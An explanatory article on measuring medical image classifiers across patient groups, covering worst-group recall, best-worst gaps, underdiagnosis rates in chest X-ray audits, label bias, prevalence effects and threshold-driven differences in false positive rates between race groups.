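# Measuring a Medical Classifier Across Patient Groups: Worst-Group Performance, Best-Worst Gaps and Underdiagnosis Rates

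## What is measured: groups, errors and one summary number

A medical classifier is a computer program that takes a patient's image or record and estimates whether the patient has a particular disease. Developers usually report its average performance across all test patients. This can hide poor performance in a small group, because a small group has little effect on the average. In a subgroup evaluation, the evaluator computes performance separately for patients who share a recorded attribute, such as women, people over 80 or people on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes), and compares the results. An intersectional subgroup shares two or more attributes, for example Black women. Much of the published evidence comes from chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released large collections of them.

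### From scores to errors

For each disease a modern classifier produces a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the disease is more likely. Take seven patients. Three have the disease, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Four are healthy, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To turn scores into decisions somebody has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which the model calls a case positive. At a threshold of 0.5 the seven patients fall into a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix:

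| | Model calls positive | Model calls negative |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 2 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) |
| Healthy | 1 (false positive) | 3 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of diseased patients it misses, here 1 of 3. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, here 1 of 4, and specificity is the share it correctly leaves unflagged, here 3 of 4. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating biomedical image analysis, lists sensitivity, true positive rate (TPR) and hit rate as synonyms for recall.

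All of these numbers depend on the threshold. If it drops to 0.35, the model also detects the third diseased patient, so recall rises to 1 while the FPR stays at 0.25. If the threshold drops further, to 0.25, a second healthy patient gets a false alarm.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one, so it needs no threshold. The seven patients, three diseased and four healthy, form 12 such pairs. The diseased patient scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a group's AUROC, which describes how well the model ranks that group's images, from recall and FPR, which describe what happens at the threshold a hospital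 uses.

Results also vary because training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order in which the program shows it the images. A number called the random seed fixes those choices. Retraining the same network on the same data with a different seed shifts the scores a little. If the patient who scored 0.6 now scores 0.45, recall at the 0.5 threshold drops from 2 of 3 to 1 of 3, even though the method is the same.

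### Why prevalence matters

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the disease. Recall is calculated only from diseased patients and the FPR only from healthy ones, so a difference in prevalence alone changes neither. Accuracy (the share of all calls that are right) and precision (the share of flagged patients who have the disease) depend on both kinds of patient, so they change with prevalence.

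Suppose a model has a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 among both younger and older patients, with 100 patients in each group. Among younger patients, 20 have the disease. The model flags 16 of them plus 8 healthy people, so its accuracy is 0.88 and its precision is 0.67. Among older patients, 50 have the disease. The model flags 40 of them plus 5 healthy people, so its accuracy is 0.85 and its precision is 0.89. The model looks worse for older patients if judged by accuracy and much better if judged by precision, even though a sick patient has the same chance of detection in either group.

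The share of images labeled "no finding" can differ widely between patient groups. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports that in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, the share is 63% for patients aged 18 to 40 and 23% for patients aged 80 and over.

In their paper on *meval*, a software toolbox for subgroup analysis, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) therefore warn against comparing groups by F1 score (which combines precision and recall) or precision-recall curves. In their test on images of skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups but AUROC did not. They attribute the accuracy differences mainly to prevalence.

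Prevalence does not explain every difference between groups, though. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes 15 subgroups that an algorithm discovered in a test of models for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Across these subgroups, prevalence ranged from 0.08 to 0.61, accuracy from 0.61 to 0.92, and recall from 0.10 to 0.98. Prevalence by itself cannot produce that range in recall. The number of subgroups that differed significantly also depended on the metric, with 7 of the 15 differing on recall, 10 on specificity and 11 on accuracy.

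### The chest X-ray collections

Four public chest X-ray collections recur in this literature. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes images from Boston, and *CheXpert* (2019) describes images from Stanford. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes a database built at the US National Institutes of Health, which grew into NIH ChestX-ray14. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) added images from Vietnam.

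| Collection | Images | Where from | Who or what made the labels | Patient attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | One Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | Software reading the radiologists' reports | Sex, age, race, insurance |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Stanford | Software reading the reports | Sex, age; race and insurance in later releases |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | NIH Clinical Center | Software reading the reports | Sex, age |
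| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | Two Vietnamese hospitals, 2018–2020 | Radiologists looking at the images | Sex and age, for some scans |

Recorded patient attributes can be outdated or missing. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) released race, ethnicity and insurance for the Stanford patients, but the insurance is what each patient had in February 2024. A patient who had private insurance on the day of the X-ray may since have turned 65 and now be listed under Medicare. VinDr-CXR has missing data. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024), which excluded images without a recorded sex or age, lists 5,323 VinDr-CXR images, under a third of the release.

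The labels may also be unreliable. Chambon and colleagues compared the CheXpert labelling software with radiologists and found an F1 score of 0.92 when the radiologists read the same written reports, but 0.35, on a small set of 154 cases, when they looked only at the images. So when an evaluator measures recall on one of the three report-labelled collections, "has the disease" roughly means "the report mentions it".

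A figure for MIMIC-CXR looks just as alarming, mostly because few of the reports checked were clear. Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist check 687 reports, and the software's precision on "no finding" was only 0.38. They had deliberately picked reports with a lot of disease, and just 30 of the 687 were clear. The software found 26 of those 30 and wrongly marked about 42 of the other 657 as clear, an FPR of about 6%. In a collection where a third of the reports were clear, the same two error rates would give a precision of about 0.87.

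### From equal opportunity to the first audits

The idea of comparing error rates across groups came to medical imaging from work on decisions such as lending. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argued against an older criterion, demographic parity, which requires a model to give positive decisions to every group at the same rate. When the true outcome is more common in one group than another, even a perfect model fails that requirement. This objection is strong in medicine, where a perfect detector of heart failure should flag a larger share of 80-year-olds than of 20-year-olds.

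They proposed to compare only people whose true outcome is the same. Write *Y* for the true outcome, *Ŷ* for the model's decision and *A* for the group. Equalized odds requires

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and for *y* = 1.

Equalized odds requires equal recall across groups (the condition for *y* = 1) and an equal FPR (the condition for *y* = 0). Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal recall. In lending, *Y* = 1 stands for a borrower who would repay, and equal opportunity gives such borrowers the same chance of a loan whatever their group. In diagnosis, *Y* = 1 stands for a patient who is ill, and equal opportunity gives ill patients in every group the same chance of having their illness detected.

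A perfect model satisfies both conditions, which was a large part of their appeal. Hardt and colleagues recognized from the start that the criteria were limited, calling them "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of outcome, decision and group. No test of this kind can distinguish between two models that have identical error rates for different reasons.

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks on chest X-rays from different mixes of male and female patients and compared AUROC between the sexes. Even when a quarter of the training images came from one sex, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with an even mix.

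The first audit to cover race, age and insurance appeared the same year. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) used equal opportunity as their standard, so they compared true positive rates. They trained the same type of network on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH images and a pool of all three. For each disease, they set the threshold that gave the best F1 score on separate validation data, and they averaged every result over five random seeds. For sex, they subtracted one group's true positive rate from the other's. For attributes with more than two groups, they subtracted the median group's rate from each group's rate, then took the difference between the highest and lowest results. Because the median cancels out, this equals the highest rate minus the lowest.

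In MIMIC-CXR, that difference between racial groups averaged 0.226 over the 14 labels, ranging from 0.119 for "no finding" to 0.440 for pneumonia. The average was 0.245 for age, 0.100 for insurance and 0.072 for sex. Hispanic patients fell below the median on 9 of the 13 disease labels. A group's share of the patients with a disease mostly did not explain how well the classifier performed on that group, and only 6 of 33 correlations were significant after correction for the number of tests.

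In the NIH images, the largest difference between age bands was 1.00, for emphysema, which means that the model detected every case in one band and none in another. Patients over 80 made up 1% of that collection, and such an extreme result probably comes from very few patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found the smallest sex and age differences in the pooled data and suggested that mixing hospitals reduces bias. Mixing may help, but the pooled average covers only the eight labels that all three collections share, so part of the improvement could come from dropping the others. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examined a different error, in which the model labels a sick patient as healthy.

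### Two choices, three models

The 2020 audit involved two separate decisions, which papers often conflate: which performance measure to compute within each group, and how to condense the group values into one number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, called the measure, such as recall or AUROC, the base metric. They called the summarizing number a "meta-metric"; the plainer term is summary metric.

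Group results are hard to compare without condensing them into a summary number. *CheXclusion* uses two sexes, five age bands, six race groups and three kinds of insurance, which make 180 possible combinations. A developer may also have hundreds of candidate models, too many to compare by looking at bar charts. Lum and colleagues collected half a dozen formulas for summarizing differences between groups, including the ratio of the best result to the worst, the average distance from the mean, and the variance.

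The two most important summary metrics here are computed from *Y*ₖ, the base metric in group *k*, on a scale where higher is better. Worst-group performance is the minimum of the *Y*ₖ, and the best-worst gap is the maximum minus the minimum. An evaluator wants high worst-group performance and a small gap.

In an invented example, three models classify the same test patients as having or not having a disease. The patients belong to groups A, B and C. The base metric is recall, which uses only the patients who have the disease, and there are 1,000 of them in A, 200 in B and 50 in C. Group sizes this unequal are normal. The test patients of Lotfinia and colleagues from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert included 10,972 White patients and 552 Hispanic or Latino patients, which is about twenty to one, like A and C.

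| | Recall in A (1,000) | Recall in B (200) | Recall in C (50) | Overall recall | Worst-group recall | Best-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.885 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Model 2 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.775 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Model 3 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.921 | 0.78 | 0.16 |

Overall recall is calculated over the patients from all groups together. Model 1 finds 900 cases in A, 168 in B and 38 in C, so its overall recall is 1,106 out of 1,250, or 0.885. Only 50 of these 1,250 patients are in group C, so overall recall would still be 0.854 even if the model missed all of them.

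Overall recall and worst-group recall both rank the models 3, 1, 2. The best-worst gap ranks them 2, 1, 3.

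## Choosing the error to count: missed diagnoses and recall

The ranking of the three models above used recall for one disease as its base metric. Audits of chest X-ray models often use the underdiagnosis rate instead, the share of patients with disease whom the model labels healthy. This error matters most in triage, where software sets the order in which doctors read X-rays, because a sick patient labeled healthy goes to the back of the queue. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who built their 2021 audit around this rate, consider the error potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis. A patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician, who may notice the mistake.

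### One error under several names

The large chest X-ray collections have a label called "no finding", which applies when none of the disease labels does. Models trained on these collections usually give it a score of its own. Write *N* = 1 if "no finding" is the true label, *N̂* = 1 if the model gives that label, and *A* for the group. The underdiagnosis rate in group *a* is

Pr(*N̂* = 1 | *N* = 0, *A* = *a*).

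The underdiagnosis rate is the false positive rate of "no finding". If we reverse the label to "any finding", the ill patients become the positives, and those the model calls healthy become false negatives. The same number is therefore the false negative rate of "any finding", or 1 minus its recall. If 200 patients in a group have some disease and the model labels 50 of them "no finding", the underdiagnosis rate is 0.25 and recall for "any finding" is 0.75.

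| What happened | Scored on "no finding" | Scored on "any finding" |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patient called healthy (underdiagnosis) | False positive | False negative |
| Healthy patient called ill (overdiagnosis) | False negative | False positive |

So a high FPR means too many false alarms if the label is pneumonia, and too many missed illnesses if the label is "no finding". The meaning of low specificity changes in the same way. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* reports that, at a fixed threshold, classifiers had lower specificity and higher recall for Black patients than for White patients in MIMIC-CXR. Because the label was "no finding", the lower specificity means that the classifiers missed disease more often in Black patients.

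Some researchers use "underdiagnosis" for another quantity, the FNR of a single disease label. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted missed cases of rare findings within each patient group. Their baseline network had an FNR of 0.86 on 13 rare labels in MIMIC-CXR, and 0.95 in the worst age group. These figures are not comparable with an underdiagnosis rate for "no finding". If a patient has a large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a small calcification, and the model flags only the effusion, the patient counts as a false negative for calcification. But the model has not labelled the patient healthy, so the case does not raise the underdiagnosis rate in the 2021 sense.

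*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* uses both definitions, the FNR for disease labels and the FPR for "no finding", and calls a difference in either one an underdiagnosis disparity. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, one such difference between patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40 was 100 percentage points, for the label "tracheostomy tube", which had 163 images. Overlooking a breathing tube is not a missed disease, although a radiologist would want the software to notice one.

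The "no finding" version also has a weakness, because it pools diseases that are not equally hard to detect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that lung lesions were more common among underdiagnosed patients than among ill patients generally, and pleural effusions less common. Suppose that every ill patient has one of these two conditions, and that in every group a model labels as healthy 5% of patients with an effusion and 40% of those with a lung lesion. If 80% of a group's ill patients have an effusion, its underdiagnosis rate is 0.12. If only 40% do, the rate is 0.26, even though patients with the same disease face the same risk in both groups.

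An evaluator of a triage tool that holds back "healthy" images should therefore measure the FPR for "no finding" first, then the FNR for individual diseases to see which diseases account for the misses. For a tool that only detects collapsed lungs, the evaluator should measure the FNR for that label.

### The 2021 audit and its successor

For the 2021 audit, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues kept most of the 2020 set-up, including the three image collections, the pooled set of 707,626 images, the five seeds and the choice of threshold by F1 score. They applied the same threshold to all patients. The network, DenseNet-121, received only the images, not the patients' recorded attributes. Disease labels marked "uncertain" or "not mentioned" counted as negative, so a patient whose report mentioned only a possible pneumonia counted as healthy.

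In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had an even higher rate. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In CheXpert and the pooled data, which allowed comparisons only by sex and age, the rates were also highest for women and younger patients.

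The NIH images showed the opposite, with the highest rates in men and in patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggested small numbers as a partial explanation, since only 37 test images from patients over 80 had the "no finding" label. But the underdiagnosis rate depends on the patients in that age band who do have a finding, and there were probably even fewer of them. Patients over 80 make up 1% of the collection, so about 64 of the 6,373 test images would be theirs, and about 27 of those would have a finding. A single image then changes the rate by almost 4 percentage points. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses that its institutes are studying, and "no finding" there means the absence of a different list of diseases.

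The team then looked at overdiagnosis and found that it was low in the groups with high underdiagnosis. If the model were simply noisier for some groups, both kinds of error should rise together. The team concluded that the pattern was "consistent only with selective algorithmic underdiagnosis".

The vision-language study, published in final form in 2025, found the same pattern in a very different kind of model. CheXzero learned by matching X-rays from MIMIC-CXR to the text of their reports, without any disease labels. On "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, it underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 more than others. The underdiagnosis rate was around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis. The pattern therefore probably doesn't depend on one network or on training with automatic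 labels. The radiologists' reports could still contribute to it, though. If radiologists wrote less about some patients' disease, CheXzero could have learned that from the text.

The same researchers also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images that had expert labels. For an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest), pleural effusion and lung opacity, the model's AUROC was about 0.92 or higher, yet its FNR differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. The radiologists read the same images, so if disease were just harder to see in some groups, their error rates should have differed by a similar amount.

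### Could the data produce the gap?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the 2021 audit could not show whether the models were biased, because the patient groups in the data differ in at least three ways. The groups differ in size and age (population shift), in how common each disease is (prevalence shift), and possibly in how often doctors miss disease and so produce a wrong label (annotation shift).

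In CheXpert, the prevalence of "no finding" is 7% among images of White women over 40, and 9% for both Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, it is 15% for White women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. Bernhardt and colleagues expect a single threshold to give unequal error rates when prevalence differs this much between groups. Prevalence alone, however, changes neither recall nor the FPR. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition for error rates to stay equal. Ill patients' images must look alike across groups, healthy patients' images must too, and the model must not use group membership.

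Chest X-rays don't meet this condition. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports that networks can predict patients' age group, race and sex from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. A disease model can therefore detect the patient's age from the image and learn that young patients are more often healthy.

In MIMIC-CXR, the share of "no finding" is 63% at ages 18 to 40 and 23% at 80 and over. If an image is equally typical of ill and healthy lungs, a well-trained network that recognizes the patient's age should score "no finding" at about 0.63 for a young patient and 0.23 for an old one. At a threshold of 0.5, it calls all young patients with such images healthy and all old ones ill. The young group therefore gets more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis than the old group. This pattern arises here even though every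 label is correct, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues inferred too much when they took it as proof of selective underdiagnosis.

Annotation shift causes a different problem, because the team split each collection at random and the test labels therefore contain the same errors as the training labels. Suppose group B has 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and doctors overlooked the disease in 20 of the ill. The test set then lists 80 patients with a finding and 120 without. Compare a perfect model with one that copies the doctors exactly:

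| Group B | Perfect model | Model that copies the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| True underdiagnosis rate | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Measured underdiagnosis rate | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Measured overdiagnosis rate | 20 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The copying model misses a fifth of the ill patients but still scores perfectly. The perfect model appears to overdiagnose group B, because it finds the 20 cases that the doctors missed. If doctors overlooked nothing in group A, an evaluator would find a gap in the fair model and none in the unfair one. Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed to a contradiction. To interpret a measured gap as bias in the model, an evaluator has to trust the test labels. But the training labels come from the same random split, so the evaluator has to trust them too, which leaves no biased labels for the model to have learned from.

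In this example, the fair model's gap is high overdiagnosis in the neglected group, whereas the 2021 audit found low overdiagnosis in such groups. So the audit's models were probably not perfect models that looked bad only because the labels were biased. Biased labels could still have caused the pattern in another way. The 20 overlooked patients raise the recorded share of "no finding" in group B from 50% to 60%, and a network that can recognize the group will treat this like a real difference in prevalence. We can't tell from the test-set error rates whether biased labels or a real difference in prevalence caused the pattern.

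The cause matters because the remedies differ. Bernhardt and colleagues say developers can correct for population and prevalence shift by resampling or reweighting the data, or adjusting thresholds. They see little alternative to relabelling the images when the problem is annotation shift.

An experiment can separate the causes if the researchers create the label errors themselves. Jones and Glocker took 11 combinations of a medical image collection and a patient attribute, and relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on unaltered labels. Where a network could not easily tell the groups apart (an AUROC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly. The more visible the group was in the image, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, while the other group mostly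 kept its accuracy. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) shows mathematically that when a model can recognize the group, it learns a separate rule for each one, so the wrong labels affect only the mislabelled group's rule. All the chest X-ray combinations had an AUROC above 0.9, so if doctors do underdiagnose some groups, a chest X-ray model is likely to learn to underdiagnose them too.

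The best evidence on prevalence and age comes from a follow-up by the objectors, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They resampled the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR test sets to correct for differences in race, age and disease prevalence. The differences in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear. Resampling cannot correct wrong labels, so the remaining differences could come from the labels, the model or a characteristic the researchers did not balance. Pfohl and colleagues recommend a related check, which reweights the whole test population to resemble one group before comparing the two, but they warn that a poorly fitted model can pass it.

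Age and sex can also confound comparisons by race. In the CheXpert sample of Glocker and colleagues, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than Asian and White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, 60% of the images of Black patients came from women, against 43% for White patients. Young patients and women have higher underdiagnosis rates in both datasets, so age and sex may explain part of the racial gap. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a second letter to *Nature Medicine*, is about this kind of confounding.

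The journal published a joint reply to both letters in 2022. The original article had anticipated some of the criticism. In it, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged that their labels came from clinical records and might contain the bias they were measuring. They also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal across groups even when prevalence differs. If a model misses more illness in one group because the disease is rarer there, the ill members of that group are still worse off.

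Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The underdiagnosis rate measures how often the model misses patients whom the test set records as ill, and a high rate is bad for those patients whatever the cause. It does not show whether the model learned doctors' mistakes. An evaluator who wants to claim that it did needs test labels from a better source.

### How good the labels are

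The 2021 article noted that nobody had checked the labelling software separately for each patient group. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* reported such a check the following year. Without seeing the images, a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. Only 64.1% of the labels were right. Johnson and colleagues' error rates imply a figure of 87% for a collection in which a third of the reports are clear, so those rates probably don't apply to ordinary reports.

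Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age. Labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40, so the software's errors are a poor explanation for high underdiagnosis among the young.

Wrong "no finding" labels could explain part of the high overdiagnosis rate among older patients. Suppose a model never raises a false alarm and detects 80% of real disease. If 36% of the test images labeled "no finding" really show disease, the model will report disease in 0.36 × 0.80, or 29%, of the images with that label. Its measured overdiagnosis rate will then be 29%, although its true rate is zero. This error grows with the share of a group's "no finding" labels that are wrong.

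The effect on the underdiagnosis rate is probably smaller. For *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen reports. The automatic "no finding" label had a precision of 0.70, close to the MIMIC-CXR result, and a recall of 0.99. The software rarely marked a clear report as diseased, so most patients it listed as ill were ill, at least according to their reports. The underdiagnosis rate uses only patients listed as ill. It may still come out too low if the ill patients wrongly listed as healthy have the mildest disease, because a model is also more likely to miss mild disease.

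Radiology reports also omit findings. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists checked CheXpert images for three findings. The original reports failed to mention an enlarged heart in 43.8% of the cases where at least one radiologist judged it definitely or probably present. This is a loose standard, since one "probably" was enough. The 2021 audit treated unmentioned findings as negative, so a patient whose only abnormality was an unreported enlarged heart went into its test set as healthy.

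*Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* gives a disagreement rate of 39.1% on enlarged hearts between two automatic labellers reading the same MIMIC-CXR reports. An evaluator who can afford to relabel only a few hundred images should relabel test images, and should have radiologists look at the images instead of the reports. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) points out in a study of mammograms that developers also need to know whether their validation labels are biased, because they use those labels to set the threshold.

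### Why the error rates and predictive values disagree

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also computed the false discovery rate of "no finding", the chance that a patient the model calls healthy is actually ill. This rate was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones, roughly the reverse of the underdiagnosis results.

Both results can be right. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 patients aged 18 to 40 and 1,000 aged 80 and over, with the MIMIC-CXR shares of "no finding" and invented error rates. The younger group has 370 ill patients. The model calls 30% of them (111) healthy and correctly clears 567 of the 630 healthy patients. The older group has 770 ill patients. The model calls 10% of them (77) healthy and correctly clears 138 of the 230 healthy patients. The underdiagnosis rate is therefore three times as high in the younger group. But the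 false discovery rate, the share of "no finding" results that are wrong, is higher in the older group, at 36% (77 of 215) compared with 16% (111 of 678). The underdiagnosis rate matters to an ill patient about to have an X-ray, while the false discovery rate matters to a doctor deciding how far to trust a "no finding" result.

Differences in prevalence cause the disagreement, as they did for precision in the earlier example of younger and older patients. Suppose a model's recall and specificity are both 0.80. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, it flags 80 ill and 180 healthy people, so its positive predictive value (PPV, another name for precision) is 80 out of 260, or 0.31. If 300 of the 1,000 are ill, the PPV is 240 out of 380, or 0.63.

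| Base metric | 10% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are healthy. Accuracy stays the same here only because recall and specificity are equal.

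The relation between these quantities has a simple form. With *p* for prevalence,

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (recall / FPR) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If two groups have the same recall and FPR but different prevalence, the first factor on the right is the same for both and the second differs, so their PPVs must differ too. The exception is a model with no errors, which has a PPV of 1 in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this incompatibility while studying COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. COMPAS had roughly equal predictive values across racial groups at most cutoffs but unequal error rates, so people could cite correct numbers to call it either fair or biased.

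*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that the result still allows groups to have equal recall and equal PPV if their FPRs can differ. In the example above, the group with 10% prevalence could keep its recall of 0.80 and reach a PPV of 0.63 if its FPR fell from 0.20 to about 0.05. To achieve this, the model would have to separate ill from healthy patients much better in that group.

Error rates also depend partly on who is in the group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes how a group's FPR falls when more low-risk people join it, because the same number of errors is divided by more people. The underdiagnosis rate behaves similarly. In the earlier example, the model missed 50 of 200 ill patients. Adding 100 patients with pneumonia so obvious that the model always catches it lowers the rate from 0.25 to 0.17, but the original 200 patients are no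 safer. For this reason alone, a hospital that sees more advanced disease in its older patients will get a lower underdiagnosis rate for them.

The choice of error also affects how successful a remedy looks. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports an attempt to reduce bias against Black patients on Medicaid, compared with White patients, by changing the data for a chest X-ray model. Measured bias fell by 14% on the true positive rate, 33% on the false negative rate, 69% on the false positive rate and 95% on precision. The true positive and false negative rates add up to 1, so the absolute gap between two groups is the same on both. Because the reductions on these two rates differ, the percentages must describe some relative measure of bias. A developer could truthfully advertise the same intervention as a 14% improvement or a 95% one, so the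 evaluator should choose the error before seeing the results.

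## Setting the threshold: when ranking is equal and error rates are not

All the error rates in the previous section depend on the threshold, and most audits of chest X-ray models apply one threshold per disease to every patient. If a model tends to give one group lower scores, that group gets lower recall and fewer false alarms, even when the model separates ill from healthy patients equally well in every group. The groups then have equal AUROCs but a large gap in recall.

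### A shifted group

Suppose a model's scores can take any value, like a neural network's raw scores before they are converted to the range from 0 to 1. In group A, healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Diseased patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC for two such distributions with means *d* apart is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. Here *d* = 1.5, so group A's AUROC is 0.856.

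Every score in group B is 0.3 lower than in group A. The distance between the average scores of ill and healthy patients is still 1.5, so the AUROC is still 0.856. But a threshold of 0.66, which gives group A a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.26, gives group B a recall of 0.71 and an FPR of 0.17. Of 100 ill patients in each group, the model misses 20 in A and 29 in B.

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. In group C, diseased patients have the same score distribution as in group A, but healthy patients have a mean score of 0.5.

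| | Healthy mean | Diseased mean | AUROC | Recall at 0.66 | FPR at 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Group B | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.856 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Group C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.760 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Recall is the same in A and C, although the model is worse for C. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because raising it to 1.16 lowers C's FPR to 0.26 but also lowers its recall to 0.63. For B, however, a threshold of 0.36 gives exactly the error rates of group A. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of gap a model has before trying to close it.

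### Race differences within one hospital

Lotfinia and colleagues looked for both kinds of gap in 117 chest X-ray models. They took nine public image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and left them unchanged ("frozen"). They then fitted a simple classifier to each encoder's features for each of 13 findings. Each model had a single threshold, set to detect 80% of the positive validation images. They compared race groups separately in the two hospitals that record race, using a significance test that allows for several images of the same patient.

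| Highest minus lowest race group | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC difference | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant recall difference | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant FPR difference | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median AUROC difference (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Median FPR difference (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |

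In Boston, the median model made 12 more false positives per 100 images without the finding in the race group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. At Stanford, the difference was 6.

If shifted scores cause these differences, the group with the fewest false alarms should also have the lowest recall. In MIMIC-CXR this was true of 60 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two orderings were unrelated. Among patients under 40 in that dataset, the models gave false alarms on a median of 13% of images of Hispanic or Latino patients and detected 50% of their findings, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. The pattern was much weaker in CheXpert, with 48 models against 39 expected. Overall, the evidence is weaker for recall than for false alarms, since no recall difference was significant in either hospital. Few images show any given finding, so chance affects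 recall more. The 117 models also share the same test patients, so their results are not independent.

The choice of encoder made little difference. The team trained 22 more encoders, some on data with equal numbers of images from each race category, and added an untrained one with random weights. The median FPR difference within hospitals was 0.096 with race-balanced training and 0.093 with the untrained encoder. However, the team always trained the classifier on top with the ordinary, unbalanced data, so the shift may arise at that step.

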